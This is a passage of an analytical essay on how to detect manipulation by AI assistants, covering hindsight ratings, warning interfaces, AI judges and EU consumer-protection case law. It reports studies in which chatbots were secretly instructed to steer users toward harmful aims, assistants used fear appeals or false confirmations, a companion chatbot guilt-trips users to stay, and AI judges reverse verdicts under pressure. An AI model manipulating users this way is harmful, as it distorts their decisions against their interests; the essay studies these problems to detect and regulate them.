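| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
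| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Right after deciding, people liked the two assistants about equally, although one had left them much worse off. This is good evidence for delaying ratings when the user will eventually discover what went wrong, as with the false booking confirmations in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

Hindsight is less useful when users learn nothing new after deciding. This was true of people who bought nothing, so anyone the assistant had wrongly discouraged from buying a good product would not have found out. Liang and colleagues also describe a failure in which a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models have them, at $770 and $950. The assistant trained on hindsight says that only the $950 model does, and she buys it. The racks adjust, so she has no reason to complain. Showing her the details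 of every dishwasher would reveal that she overspent by $180, but the traveller would still have a problem even if she knew everything about the policy she bought and the alternatives.

The theory behind the method explains why. Liang and colleagues define the benefit to the user as

U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is how good the first step after the conversation is for her, r₁ is how good the second is, and so on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. They prove that if a rater sees enough of these steps, her comparisons will come as close as we like to the ones she would make if she saw them all. A longer wait therefore gives a better measure of U. But U begins when the conversation ends, so it leaves out how the assistant got her to decide.

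In the earlier formula, a rating f(d, m) depends on the decision d and the user's state of mind m. Hindsight adds o, what she learns about the outcome, so the rating becomes f(d, m, o). If a plain offer and the frightening stories lead to the same decision, state of mind and outcome, they still get the same rating.

The traveller's judgement in hindsight also depends on luck, because what she learns depends on how her trip went. Averaging over many trips would remove the luck, but the developer would then learn whether the insurance is worth buying, which is still a question about benefit rather than manipulation.

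### Telling users and asking again

Telling the user how the assistant influenced her comes closer to Christman's condition, because she can then judge how she came to want the insurance as well as whether she is glad to have it. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested a way of doing this during a conversation. They had 488 people in the United States ask a chatbot for advice on a topic chosen from a short list. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to steer participants towards a harmful aim, such as taking high risks with their money.

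About half of the participants used DISARM, an interface that interrupted after the chatbot's third reply to warn them that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag appeared under each reply that used a manipulative tactic. Users could click to see the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic, how it might be influencing them and what hidden aim it might serve.

Participants rated a belief related to the chatbot's aim from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Those without DISARM moved 15.3 points in the chatbot's intended direction, and those with it moved 3.3. Ratings had room to drift upwards because the researchers offered topics that people had rated low, but this applies to both groups. Confidence rose by about 11 points in both groups, so asking people how sure they were would not have shown which group the chatbot had influenced more.

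Afterwards, the researchers told everyone that they had designed the chatbot to manipulate, revealed its hidden aim, and asked them to rate the advice again.

| Rating of the advice (1 to 7) | Without DISARM, before the reveal | Without DISARM, after | With DISARM, before the reveal | With DISARM, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.15 |
| Biased | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 | 5.85 |
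| Helpful | 4.74 | 4.09 | 3.70 | 3.29 |
| "I plan to act on it" | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 | 2.81 |

The group without DISARM resembles the traveller, because its members gave their approval before they learned about the influence. Their ratings then became less favourable on every measure, so some of their approval had depended on not knowing. But even after learning that the chatbot had a harmful aim, they rated its advice as slightly more helpful than not, on average.

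They also remained more favourable than the people who had used DISARM, although both groups now knew the hidden aim. Their early approval may have lasted, or DISARM may have informed its users better by showing them specific phrases and tactics rather than making a single announcement at the end. The design cannot separate these explanations, but a developer who tells users afterwards should probably not expect the same result as telling them during the conversation.

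The researchers did not ask people to rate the original belief again after the reveal, so we do not know whether the 15-point shift persisted. In the e-book experiment, most readers who had kept their book still kept it after the reveal, but that reveal was much milder because it contained no accusation that the chatbot had manipulated them.

### Defended choices and loaded warnings

People may stand by a decision because they endorse it or because they are used to defending it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers to a series of requests. In a fifth of cases, the next page showed them the answer they had rejected, described it as their choice and asked them to justify it. Participants detected only 9% of these swaps. One had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, this participant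 praised the rejected answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet, as specific and accurate.

These participants had nothing at stake and may not have cared much which answer was better, whereas the traveller knows that she bought insurance. Some also gave reasons that fitted their original choice, which suggests that they remembered it and didn't notice the swap. But the experiment does show that people readily give reasons for a choice they did not make. If a developer asks the traveller why she bought the policy, she may sincerely give the reasons a careful buyer would have had.

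*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often construct preferences on the spot from cues in the situation, especially on questions about values. If so, asking again may produce a new preference instead of recovering one that the assistant had distorted. In the paper's analysis, leaving out the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

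A warning is one of those cues. Telling someone that a chatbot "could be manipulative" gives her a judgement as well as facts, and she may rate its advice lower to show that she was not fooled. In the advice experiment by Cheng and colleagues, telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered its ratings without detectably reducing its influence. Every participant in the DISARM study talked to a manipulative chatbot, so we cannot tell from the study whether the same warning would also turn people against an honest one. Smith and colleagues' results give some cause for concern, since trust in AI assistants in general fell in both groups after the reveal.

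Warnings can also backfire. Smith and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest sometimes made people give biased advice too much weight or feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

A user's second rating could therefore be too high because she is defending her choice, or too low because the warning put her off. A notice that gives the facts without calling them manipulation might help. The traveller could learn that the assistant left out how often people make claims, and that customers who hear its stories buy more often. She could then approve of or object to those specific practices.

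Whoever writes such a notice must know what the assistant did. Smith and colleagues knew because they had the chatbot choose a tactic before writing each reply, and DISARM displayed that choice. An assistant that tells frightening stories because raters liked them may have no such plan to display. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics from the text of 100 replies alone, their agreement was moderate, between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's labels barely agreed with theirs (0.01 to 0.11).

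### Asking someone else

An outside reader has some advantages over the user, because she has not been through the sales pitch, has no purchase to defend, and can look for things a customer would overlook. A careful reader of the traveller's transcript could see that the assistant never mentioned the odds and that it combined the insurance with the payment. The model that graded Claude conversations for Sharma and colleagues flagged conspiracy theories that users had rated highly.

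But it is hard to tell from a transcript how much the conversation affected the user. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, measured the beliefs of 1,035 people before and after they talked to a chatbot, which in some versions had a hidden aim. GPT-4o then scored the transcripts using several existing tests for manipulative or unethical persuasion. Most scores were almost unrelated to how far people's beliefs had moved, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. A general rating of persuasiveness correlated a little more strongly, at 0.14.

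Shen and colleagues rightly point out that these tests were not built to predict belief change. Manipulation can fail, and an honest argument can change someone's mind. So they also asked four language models to predict each person's final belief from the transcript and the starting belief. The predictions correlated moderately with the real changes (0.38 to 0.46), but even the best model was off by about 14 points on average. Beliefs moved by an average of about 16 points in either direction, so always predicting no change would have been nearly as accurate. Adding the person's demographics and personality scores made little difference.

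*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a much larger Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, also found that a model can use more manipulative tactics without changing more minds. Researchers gave a model a hidden goal and, in one version, told it to use manipulative tactics. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of its replies contained such a tactic with that instruction, compared with 8.8% when it had only the goal. Yet the two versions were about equally good at changing people's minds. Appeals to fear were associated with less change. A reader who spots the hospital stories has found something worth questioning, but cannot infer that they are why the traveller bought the insurance.

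The reader also lacks facts about the traveller that may not appear in the transcript, such as whether she had read about medical costs before the conversation, had already decided to buy, or had asked the assistant months ago to push her. A reader who assumes she was an ordinary customer may see manipulation where there was none, or may miss it because the stories would not have persuaded the reader.

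### What users know that judges do not

Users sometimes reveal such facts when they complain. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user objected to an answer or asked for clarification. They had models revise each answer once with the user's comment and once without. According to an AI checker, the comment raised the share of revisions that fixed the problem from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one.

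They then asked an AI judge which revision was better, without showing it the user's comment. When only the revision based on the comment had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. The judge could also declare a tie, so 50% is not the rate expected from guessing. A developer who relied on this judge would often have discarded the answer that gave the user what she had asked for.

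The figures from real conversations are not very reliable, because the AI checker and a human annotator agreed only weakly on which problems a revision had fixed. In a cleaner test, the researchers inserted errors into good answers, so they knew what needed fixing, and the checker agreed well with people. The judge still chose the large model's corrected answer only 54.6% of the time. But those errors were visible in the text, so this test shows that AI judges overlook mistakes, not that users have private knowledge.

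The study may understate what users know. The researchers removed comments that reflected one person's wishes, such as a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe, because they wanted improvements that would suit everyone. Those wishes matter most for detecting manipulation, because we need to know what this traveller wanted before the assistant began telling its stories.

AI judges can also change their verdicts under social pressure. Wu applied mild pressure to a range of language models after they had chosen between two answers, and the median model reversed its choice 91.4% of the time. So a developer who questions an unwelcome verdict may well get a different one.

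None of this makes the user's approval sufficient to detect manipulation. Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied faulty answers, not manipulation, and their users had noticed something wrong and said so. The traveller has information that no judge has, but she is content, so she has no reason to volunteer it.

### Which cases remain

Delayed, informed and outside judgement work best on different versions of the traveller's story. In the first, she discovers that her bank card already covered her and regrets buying the policy. In the second, the card covered her but she never finds out. In the third, the policy was worth having and she is happy with it, though she would have declined a plain offer. In the fourth, she had asked the assistant to frighten her into buying insurance, so a good test should not flag manipulation.

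The third version is the hardest. Someone can tell her about the stories, and a reader can point out the missing odds, but neither she nor the reader saw what she would have done after a plain offer.

| The traveller's case | Ask her later | Tell her how the assistant influenced her, then ask | Have an outsider read the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regretted influence | Reveals her regret, if she has made the discovery by then | Reveals her objection, and may prompt it earlier | Reveals the tactics but not her regret |
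| Harmful but unrecognised influence | Misses it, unless someone tells her about the card | May reveal an objection to the stories, but not the double payment | Reveals the tactics, but the reader does not know about the card |
| Harmless but unrecognised influence | Misses it, because the outcome gives her no reason to object | May reveal an objection, but her answer could reflect the warning or a wish to defend her choice | May reveal the tactics, but not whether they changed her decision |
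| Knowingly accepted influence | Raises no alarm if she is still content | Confirms that she accepts it, unless the warning puts her off | May raise a false alarm if her request is not in the transcript |

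## The legal test of a changed decision

In the hardest version of the traveller's case, she is content, the policy was worth having, and nobody knows what she would have done after a plain offer. For about two decades, EU consumer law has required courts to consider that hypothetical decision, under the European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), or UCPD. Member states wrote the directive into national law, which national authorities and courts apply, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settles disputes about the directive's meaning.

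### How a practice becomes unfair

Under the directive's general clause, a trader's practice is unfair if it falls short of "professional diligence" (the skill and care that customers can reasonably expect of an honest business) and distorts, or is likely to distort, their economic behaviour. More detailed rules cover the two most common kinds of unfair practice. Misleading practices deceive customers or keep necessary information from them. Aggressive practices impair their freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence. An annex lists practices that are always unfair.

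| Route | What an authority has to show about the practice | Must a changed decision be likely? |
|---|---|---|
| General clause (Article 5) | It lacks professional diligence and impairs customers' ability to make an informed decision | Yes |
| Misleading action (Article 6) | It contains false information, or deceives people even though the facts are correct | Yes |
| Misleading omission (Article 7) | It leaves out or hides information that customers need | Yes |
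| Aggressive practice (Articles 8 and 9) | It significantly impairs freedom of choice by harassment, coercion or undue influence | Yes |
| Banned list (Annex I) | It matches a description on the list | No |

If a practice is on the list, nobody has to work out what customers would otherwise have decided. The list includes demanding payment for products that nobody ordered, directly urging children to buy in advertisements, and making materially inaccurate claims about the danger to people's personal security if they don't buy. This last entry doesn't cover the frightening insurance stories, because they were true, so an authority would have to use one of the other routes.

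### What the definitions require

Article 2(e) defines material distortion in two parts. The practice must "appreciably impair the consumer's ability to make an informed decision", and it must thereby lead to a decision "that he would not have taken otherwise". A good discount can change what people buy without impairing that ability, so it doesn't meet the definition, and the directive's preamble explicitly allows incentives and brand advertising that work this way. An impairment that changes no decision doesn't meet the definition either.

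This is close to the working definition of manipulation. The main difference is the word "informed", because it is easier to judge whether a decision was informed when a price was left out than when a fear was exaggerated.

The directive's test covers "transactional decisions", which Article 2(k) defines as decisions about "whether, how and on what terms" to buy a product, pay for it, keep it, dispose of it or use a contractual right. Deciding to do nothing also counts, so a trader can break the rules by talking someone out of cancelling.

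Article 2(j) defines undue influence, one of the ways a practice can be aggressive, as "exploiting a position of power" to put pressure on the customer in a way that significantly limits her ability to make an informed decision. The trader need not use or threaten physical force.

None of these definitions mentions satisfaction. In the earlier formula for ratings, f(d, m), d is the customer's decision and m is her state of mind afterwards. The legal test compares d with d₀, the decision she would have taken without the practice, and leaves out m. A court can even prohibit a practice before a trader begins it, when there are no customers whose satisfaction could be measured. The court does not need proof of actual loss, intention or negligence.

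The traveller's contentment could become part of the case. Keeping a product is a transactional decision, so if she keeps the policy because she is still frightened when she could cancel it, she may be making a second distorted decision.

The directive also eases the worry about telling satisfied adults that somebody wronged them. It leaves the validity of contracts to other laws, so an authority can stop the assistant from selling insurance this way and get later customers a fairer offer, while the traveller keeps the policy she is glad to have.

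### What "otherwise" means

The directive does not specify the baseline for judging what someone would "otherwise" have decided. For the traveller, the baseline might be someone who heard no offer or someone who heard a plain one.

The English High Court considered causation in *Office of Fair Trading v Purely Creative* (2011), when the directive still applied in the United Kingdom. The companies had sent letters and scratch cards telling people they had won prizes. People could claim by ringing a premium-rate number, among other ways, and most received something of little value. Mr Justice Briggs treated causation as a "but for" question, asking whether the average consumer would have decided differently without the misleading act or omission.

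Under this approach, a court removes the trader's fault and leaves the rest of the situation in place. The CJEU reasoned similarly in *UPC Magyarország* (2015), where a cable company had told a customer the wrong end date for a period he had paid for. The court compared his decision with the one he would have taken if the company had given the right date, which is a better comparison than the decision he would have taken with no reply. For the traveller, the equivalent baseline is an offer of the same insurance that states the price and cover and describes the risk fairly.

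Even with a clear baseline, whether a changed decision is "likely" can depend on whom the court considers. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the stories raised the number of buyers from 20 to 50 in every 100 travellers. If the stories put nobody off, the chance that they changed a person's decision was 30% for a random traveller who heard them and 60% for a random buyer from that group. A court that required a changed decision to be more likely than not would therefore find the test met for the buyer but not for the traveller.

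The directive's standard is the average consumer. Its preamble states that this is "not a statistical test", which leaves judges to determine that consumer's typical reaction. An experiment with two groups of customers would be strong evidence of the stories' effect, but the court would still have to make that judgement.

### How early a decision counts

The CJEU's *Trento Sviluppo v AGCM* (2013) arose from a leaflet for a group of Italian supermarkets. In spring 2008, the leaflet advertised reductions of up to 50%, with a laptop among the offers. A shopper went to the store in Trento during the promotion, found that the laptop was not available and complained. The Italian competition authority fined two companies.

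The Italian version of the directive could be read as making a practice misleading whenever it contained false information. The CJEU rejected that reading and held that the practice must also be likely to make the consumer take a different transactional decision, so a lie nobody would act on is not a misleading action under Article 6. Likewise, an assistant could try a manipulative tactic that has no chance of changing any decision and stay within the rules, unless the tactic was on the banned list. Noggle would still call the attempt manipulative.

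In the same judgment, the CJEU made the test much wider in another respect, holding that a "transactional decision" covers any decision directly related to whether to buy, including the decision to enter the shop. Suppose a man comes in for the cheap laptop, finds none, and goes home happy with some coffee he bought instead. He still made a trip he would not have made without the leaflet, and he made it before buying the coffee that satisfied him.

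National courts have applied similar reasoning. In *Purely Creative*, Briggs treated even choosing to respond to a promotion by posting a letter or making a premium-rate call as a transactional decision. The German Federal Court of Justice held in *Geo-Targeting* (2016) that opening an online sales portal also counts as one, because it is the online equivalent of walking into a shop. But in a case about advertisements for bedroom furniture, the same court held that deciding to look more closely at an advertisement is not a transactional decision.

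This limit matters for an assistant because a conversation has no clear equivalent to entering a shop. The traveller moves from chatting about her flight to considering insurance within one conversation, and it is unclear at which message she makes a decision directly related to buying. Her final purchase plainly qualifies, so the question matters more when the assistant has kept someone talking without selling anything.

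### One customer and a small mistake

The customer in *UPC Magyarország*, Mr Szabó, wanted to cancel his cable television on the last day he had paid for. UPC told him that his latest bill ran to 10 February 2011, but it ran only to 10 January. He cancelled from the later date, and UPC billed him a further 5,243 forints while he was also paying another provider. The consumer authority fined UPC 25,000 forints.

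A Budapest court cancelled the fine because it thought that a clerical error affecting one customer was not a "practice", that UPC had not intended to mislead him, and that he could have found the right date elsewhere. The CJEU rejected all three arguments. The directive sets no minimum number of victims, and it would be extremely difficult for a customer to prove that the company had misled others. The lack of intention and the small size of the loss were irrelevant. Member states may still consider intention, frequency and the degree of harm when they set the penalty.

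This helps with assistants in two ways. A chatbot may never use the same words twice, so a rule that applied only to repeated messages would miss most of its output. Nobody has to find out what the model intended, which Noggle's account would require. The company is a trader, and the assistant's messages are part of how it sells.

The judgment is less helpful about true stories, because the date UPC gave Szabó was wrong. Article 6 also covers cases where the overall presentation deceives even though every fact is correct, and an authority could argue that this happened to the traveller. The article includes deception about the need for a service and about the risks a consumer may face, both of which are relevant to travel insurance. The authority would have to show that the stories gave the average consumer a false picture of those risks.

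The authority could also rely on what the assistant left out. When a trader invites someone to buy, Article 7 automatically treats the price and the main characteristics of the product as material. The odds of a large hospital bill are not on that list, so the authority would have to argue that people need them to decide about insurance. This argument seems more promising because it does not depend on measuring her fear. It also resembles Barnhill's advice to look for the feature that prompts the complaint.

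### Choosing without knowing

The CJEU's *Wind Tre* (2018) concerned SIM cards that two Italian phone companies had sold with internet and voicemail services already switched on. Customers paid for using these services unless they asked for them to be switched off, and the companies had not clearly told them that the services were there or what they cost. Phones could connect to the internet without their owners' knowledge. After complaints, the competition authority fined one company €200,000 and the other €250,000.

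An Italian court asked whether this was undue influence or "inertia selling", the listed practice of demanding payment for something the customer has not ordered. The CJEU chose inertia selling, subject to the Italian court's checks on the facts. The judges reasoned that a customer has ordered a service only if she chose it freely, which she can't do if she knows neither that it exists nor what it costs. They considered it irrelevant that some customers had consciously dialled their voicemail, or that they could have switched the services off.

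The CJEU classified the practice as one on the banned list, then expressly declined to examine it under the rules on aggressive practices. So *Wind Tre* doesn't establish that a lack of information is undue influence, though it is easy to read it that way.

Its relevance to the traveller depends on whether the assistant clearly told her, at the payment step, that the total now included insurance. If it didn't, her case is close to that of the SIM buyers, and her click on "pay" would show no more than a voicemail customer's phone call did. If she saw the insurance and its price and paid anyway, "inertia selling" describes her case poorly, and the remaining complaint is about how the assistant brought her to that point.

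A more specific EU rule on air fares may also apply. It requires customers to opt in to optional extras, and in *ebookers.com* (2012) the CJEU applied it to cancellation insurance that a travel website had included in the price of flights by default, even though a separate company provided the insurance. A company that followed this rule would have to let the traveller choose whether to add the insurance, whatever stories she had heard beforehand.

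### When pressure impairs choice

The CJEU came closer to the ordinary idea of manipulation in *Orange Polska* (2019). Orange sold phone contracts in Poland online and by telephone, then sent a courier with the documents. Customers had to sign while the courier waited or not sign at all. Poland's consumer authority considered this aggressive. Two lower courts disagreed, according to Beinsured's *The Court of Justice of the EU will deal with concluding distance*, because customers had already chosen their product and could have read the contract on the website. Poland's Supreme Court then referred the case to the CJEU.

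The CJEU held that asking a customer to sign a contract in front of a courier is not aggressive in itself, even if she has no time to study the papers at her convenience. Agence Europe's *Court clarifies notion of unfair commercial practice* describes her chance to read the contract before the visit as decisive, and the national court had to check that she had one. But lacking that chance would not have been enough to make the practice aggressive. The consumer-law commentary *ECJ in Orange Polska* (2019) explains that the judges were looking for something more in the trader's conduct, such as active pressure amounting to "the forced conditioning of the consumer's will".

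As Vogel & Vogel (2019) summarise the ruling, the practice becomes aggressive if the courier makes the customer uncomfortable or confuses her thinking about the decision. In the court's examples, he tells her that she will get worse terms if she delays, that she risks contractual penalties, or that his employer may give him a bad assessment if she doesn't sign.

The last example is a guilt trip. It can count as undue influence even though it contains no threat to the customer and may be true. A companion chatbot that tells a user how lonely it will be if she cancels her subscription does much the same thing, although no court has yet had to decide whether the comparison holds. Under the directive, courts must also consider whether a trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair someone's judgement. An assistant that remembers a user's recent bereavement and brings it up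 while selling life insurance would be an obvious candidate.

The traveller's assistant is a harder case. The merged payment step hurries her, but the courier in *Orange Polska* also hurried customers, and that alone was not enough to make the practice aggressive. The stories frightened her without threatening her, and it is debatable whether an assistant she could have closed at any time was exploiting a position of power. *Orange Polska* gives little guidance on how much pressure customers should be able to withstand, which *ECJ in Orange Polska* criticises. The rules on misleading practices seem to fit her case better than the rules on aggression.

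Offering insurance together with another product isn't necessarily aggressive either, as the CJEU held in *Compass Banca* (2024), a case about loans.

### Design as pressure

Regulators have begun to apply these rules to the design of digital products. In May 2024, the Dutch consumer authority, ACM, fined Epic Games about €1.1 million over the shop in its game *Fortnite*, where players buy outfits for their characters. Part of the fine was for messages such as "Get it now", which ACM treated as direct appeals to children to buy. Such appeals are on the banned list, so ACM did not have to show that the messages had changed what any child bought.

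The rest concerned countdown timers, which pressured children to buy an item before it disappeared. ACM found that some items were still on sale after their timers had run out. Even if a child was thrilled with an outfit she bought in a hurry, both complaints would still have been valid.

Epic disputed the findings and said it would appeal. The decision therefore shows how a regulator applies the rules to an interface, and carries less weight than a court's ruling. It also deals with features that anyone can see on a screen, whereas an assistant can create the same urgency for one user during a conversation, with a sentence that nobody at the company has read.

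It is uncertain how far the rules apply to digital design. *The Legal Uncertainty of the Regulatory Regime Governing Online Choice Architecture* (Jakubek, 2026) argues that recent case law has changed the standards behind EU consumer law but left them ambiguous. According to the paper, the scope of "transactional decision" determines how far every prohibition outside the banned list applies. The Danish government had asked the European Commission to revise that definition and to clarify how undue influence applies to personalised persuasion.

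### Staying as a decision

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November, would replace the UCPD. It would keep the general clause, the rules on misleading and aggressive practices, and the list of banned practices. But it would be a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, instead of a directive that 27 countries write into their own laws. It would also add rules, including on influencer marketing, personalisation, addictive design and, in Article 10, manipulative interfaces.

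According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposed act contains nearly twenty new obligations, and breaking any of them would automatically count as unfair. The Commission could itself investigate widespread infringements and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, have not yet taken positions on the proposal.

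Early reactions are mixed. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports the Commission's estimate that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers each year, but argues that the measures leave too much of the work to users. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) sees significant advances in the proposal but leaves open how well it would protect people when AI agents are involved.

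The most interesting change for assistants may be a small one in Article 3(3) of the proposal, which would count continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. The Commission already took this view in its 2021 guidance on the UCPD, which gave scrolling through a feed as an example. Unlike that guidance, the new definition would bind courts.

At present, a free chatbot that persuades someone to stay for another hour may not have affected any decision to buy. Article 3(3) would treat staying as the relevant decision. For example, a user might tell her companion chatbot that she is going to bed, and it might reply that it was just about to tell her a secret. If she stayed until two in the morning, enjoyed it and rated the conversation highly, an authority could still ask whether the reply impaired her ability to make an informed decision about staying, and whether she would otherwise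 have gone to bed. It would not need to wait for her to buy something or complain.

Companies can often get evidence about the second question from tests on real users, like those that Meta ran on its AI characters. A randomised test of the bedtime reply would show how many users it kept awake. The company would probably have run the test to find out whether the reply worked, and an authority could use the same figures to see how many decisions the reply had changed.

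The test might also cover flattery, because affirming advice made people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments say they were more likely to come back, though they might not actually do so.

But longer use alone would prove very little. People also stay with an assistant because it is helping them with their tax return, and a gripping novel keeps readers up late without wronging them. The case would therefore depend almost entirely on the other half of the test, the impairment of an informed decision, and it isn't obvious what information a person needs to decide whether to keep chatting. She might need to know that the company rewards the assistant for prolonging conversations, but she could know that and still find the secret hard to resist, like Klenk's Zaire with the advertisements for baby products. In that case, an authority would do better to argue undue influence or use the proposal's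 separate rules on addictive design.

### Advice that sells nothing

Many of the questions people ask assistants have nothing to do with a purchase. A user might ask whether to end a friendship or how to vote, be steered towards an answer, and be grateful for it. The UCPD applies only to commercial practices, which must be directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product. Its preamble excludes practices that traders carry out primarily for other purposes.

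A lawyer could reply that the assistant is itself a product. The *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD)* now includes digital services and digital content in its definition of a product, and *UPC Magyarország* confirms that what a company tells existing customers can be a commercial practice. So advice from a subscription chatbot may well be connected with the supply of the chatbot.

That argument brings the conversation within the directive, but not the decision that matters most to the user. Ending a friendship isn't a decision about whether to buy, keep or pay for anything. If the assistant flattered her into it, an authority could at most examine whether the flattery also led her to renew her subscription or, under Article 3(3), to keep using the service.

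Most of the users whom Sharma and colleagues studied would be in this position. Sending a partner a message in words that are not one's own, or coming to believe in a conspiracy, is not a transactional decision. The UCPD's test of what the person would otherwise have decided makes as much sense for a message to a partner as for an insurance policy, but the directive gives courts no power to apply it to such messages. Other laws may apply to these users' conversations, including the EU's AI Act, which bans some manipulative AI systems.

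## Whose decision counts: the average consumer

A court that applies the UCPD to the traveller's insurance considers what the average consumer would have decided after a plain offer, so it does not have to work out what the traveller herself would have decided. Because the court is not examining her decision, it has another reason to ignore her satisfaction. Selling insurance this way could be unfair even if she were an actuary who could not be frightened by a story. But the result depends on how careful the average consumer is assumed to be.

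### Six-grain eggs

The CJEU settled on its description of the average consumer in *Gut Springenheide* (1998). A German company sold eggs labelled "6-Korn – 10 frische Eier" ("six-grain, ten fresh eggs"), with a slip in each pack praising the feed's effect on the eggs. The six grains made up only 60% of the feed, and food inspectors objected that shoppers would think the hens ate nothing else. Germany's Federal Administrative Court asked the CJEU whether it should find out what real shoppers expected or apply an objective standard.

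The CJEU told national courts to start from the presumed expectations of an average consumer who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". The concept grew out of trade disputes, which helps explain why the court did not choose someone more gullible. Nicholas Emiliou, an Advocate General who advises the CJEU, recalls in the *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou delivered on 25 April 2024* that judges were weighing the risk of misleading consumers against the free movement of goods. If a country could ban any label that its most careless shoppers might misread, it could keep out many foreign products. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, trace this approach to *Cassis de Dijon* (1979), in which the court preferred informing consumers to prohibiting traders' practices.

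In 2005 the EU legislature put the same description into recital 18 of the UCPD's preamble. Under the recital, judges are to use their own judgement to determine this consumer's "typical reaction", taking social, cultural and linguistic factors into account.

Suppose a survey found that 30% of shoppers believed the hens ate only the six grains. Under a statistical test, a court would compare that figure with a threshold. German courts had often prohibited advertising that misled as few as 10 or 15% of the public. Under recital 18, no percentage decides the case. A judge could find the label misleading because a reasonably attentive shopper would believe the hens ate nothing else. Another label might confuse 60% of shoppers and still be lawful if they had all ignored a large, clear notice that the judge thinks a reasonable person would have read.

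There are practical reasons for this approach. A company has to decide whether a label is lawful before anyone has bought the eggs, and a small consumer group may be unable to pay for a survey. But judges have had more practice than most people at reading small print, so they may misjudge ordinary shoppers.

### What surveys and experiments can add

In *Gut Springenheide*, the CJEU observed that national courts can usually decide without a survey. But it allowed a court that finds a case particularly difficult to use a consumer poll or an expert's report as guidance for its own judgment, if its national law permits this. It also left national law to determine what share of consumers must be misled to justify a ban.

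The legal commentary *Who is the average consumer?* (2024) argues that courts should not treat the question as purely empirical, even with the help of behavioural science or AI, because judges are also deciding how much protection consumers ought to have. This seems right, but a "typical reaction" is still partly a matter of fact. A judge who believes that most borrowers read every page of a contract is mistaken, and a survey could correct that belief.

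An experiment can also show an effect that matters little in law. If an assistant has a million customers, an experiment could reliably detect the effect of a sales message that changes one decision in a hundred. Sent to every customer, the message would change 10,000 decisions, yet a judge might reasonably conclude that it doesn't change the typical customer's decision.

### When correct information is not enough

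An accurate label may not protect a trader, even though a "reasonably observant" consumer might be expected to read it. In *Teekanne* (2015), the packaging of a fruit tea called "Felix raspberry and vanilla adventure" showed raspberries and vanilla flowers, but the tea contained no raspberry, vanilla or flavouring made from them. The list of ingredients was correct, and a shopper who read it could have worked this out.

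The CJEU held that even a correct and complete list of ingredients may fail to correct a false impression that the rest of the packaging creates. Germany's Federal Court of Justice later found that the packaging was misleading. The judges applied food-labelling rules, not the UCPD, but they used the same average consumer standard.

In *Canal Digital Danmark* (2016), a UCPD case, a satellite television company charged its subscribers a monthly fee and a further fee every six months for the card that decoded the broadcasts. Its advertising gave the monthly fee much more prominence. The CJEU held that splitting a price and stressing one part is misleading if the average consumer is likely to get a false impression of a good price and to decide differently as a result. A viewer could have found both fees and added them up, but the company could not rely on everybody doing so.

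In *Deroo-Blanquart* (2016), an earlier case about computers sold with pre-installed software, the court said that a trader may satisfy the requirement of fairness "particularly if correct information is provided". Emiliou reads this to mean that correct information is one relevant circumstance but does not guarantee fairness.

So linking to the full policy document would not automatically excuse the assistant that sold the traveller her insurance. But the tea drinkers and television viewers had formed false beliefs about an ingredient or a price, whereas the traveller was right that a hospital bill abroad can ruin a person.

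### The bank that sold loans and insurance together

The CJEU gave its fullest account of the average consumer in *Compass Banca* (2024). The case concerned an Italian bank, Compass Banca, that offered personal loans alongside insurance between January 2015 and July 2018. The insurance covered events such as illness, which were unrelated to the loan but could make it harder to repay. Customers could get a loan without the insurance, but those who bought both signed the two contracts at the same time.

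Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, thought that many borrowers saw the loan and the insurance as one inseparable offer, and that the bank had not properly told them the insurance was optional. The bank disputed this, but agreed during the investigation to let every customer cancel the insurance without affecting the loan and to refund unused premiums.

The AGCM also wanted seven days between the two signatures. The bank considered that disproportionate. It proposed instead to contact customers seven days after they had signed, ask whether they still wanted the insurance, and pay that week's premium itself.

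This disagreement closely resembles the one about the traveller's thumbs-up. The bank offered to check whether people approved of a decision they had already made, while the AGCM wanted to give them time before they made it. The AGCM found the offer insufficient. In 2019 it prohibited the practice as aggressive and fined the bank €4.7 million.

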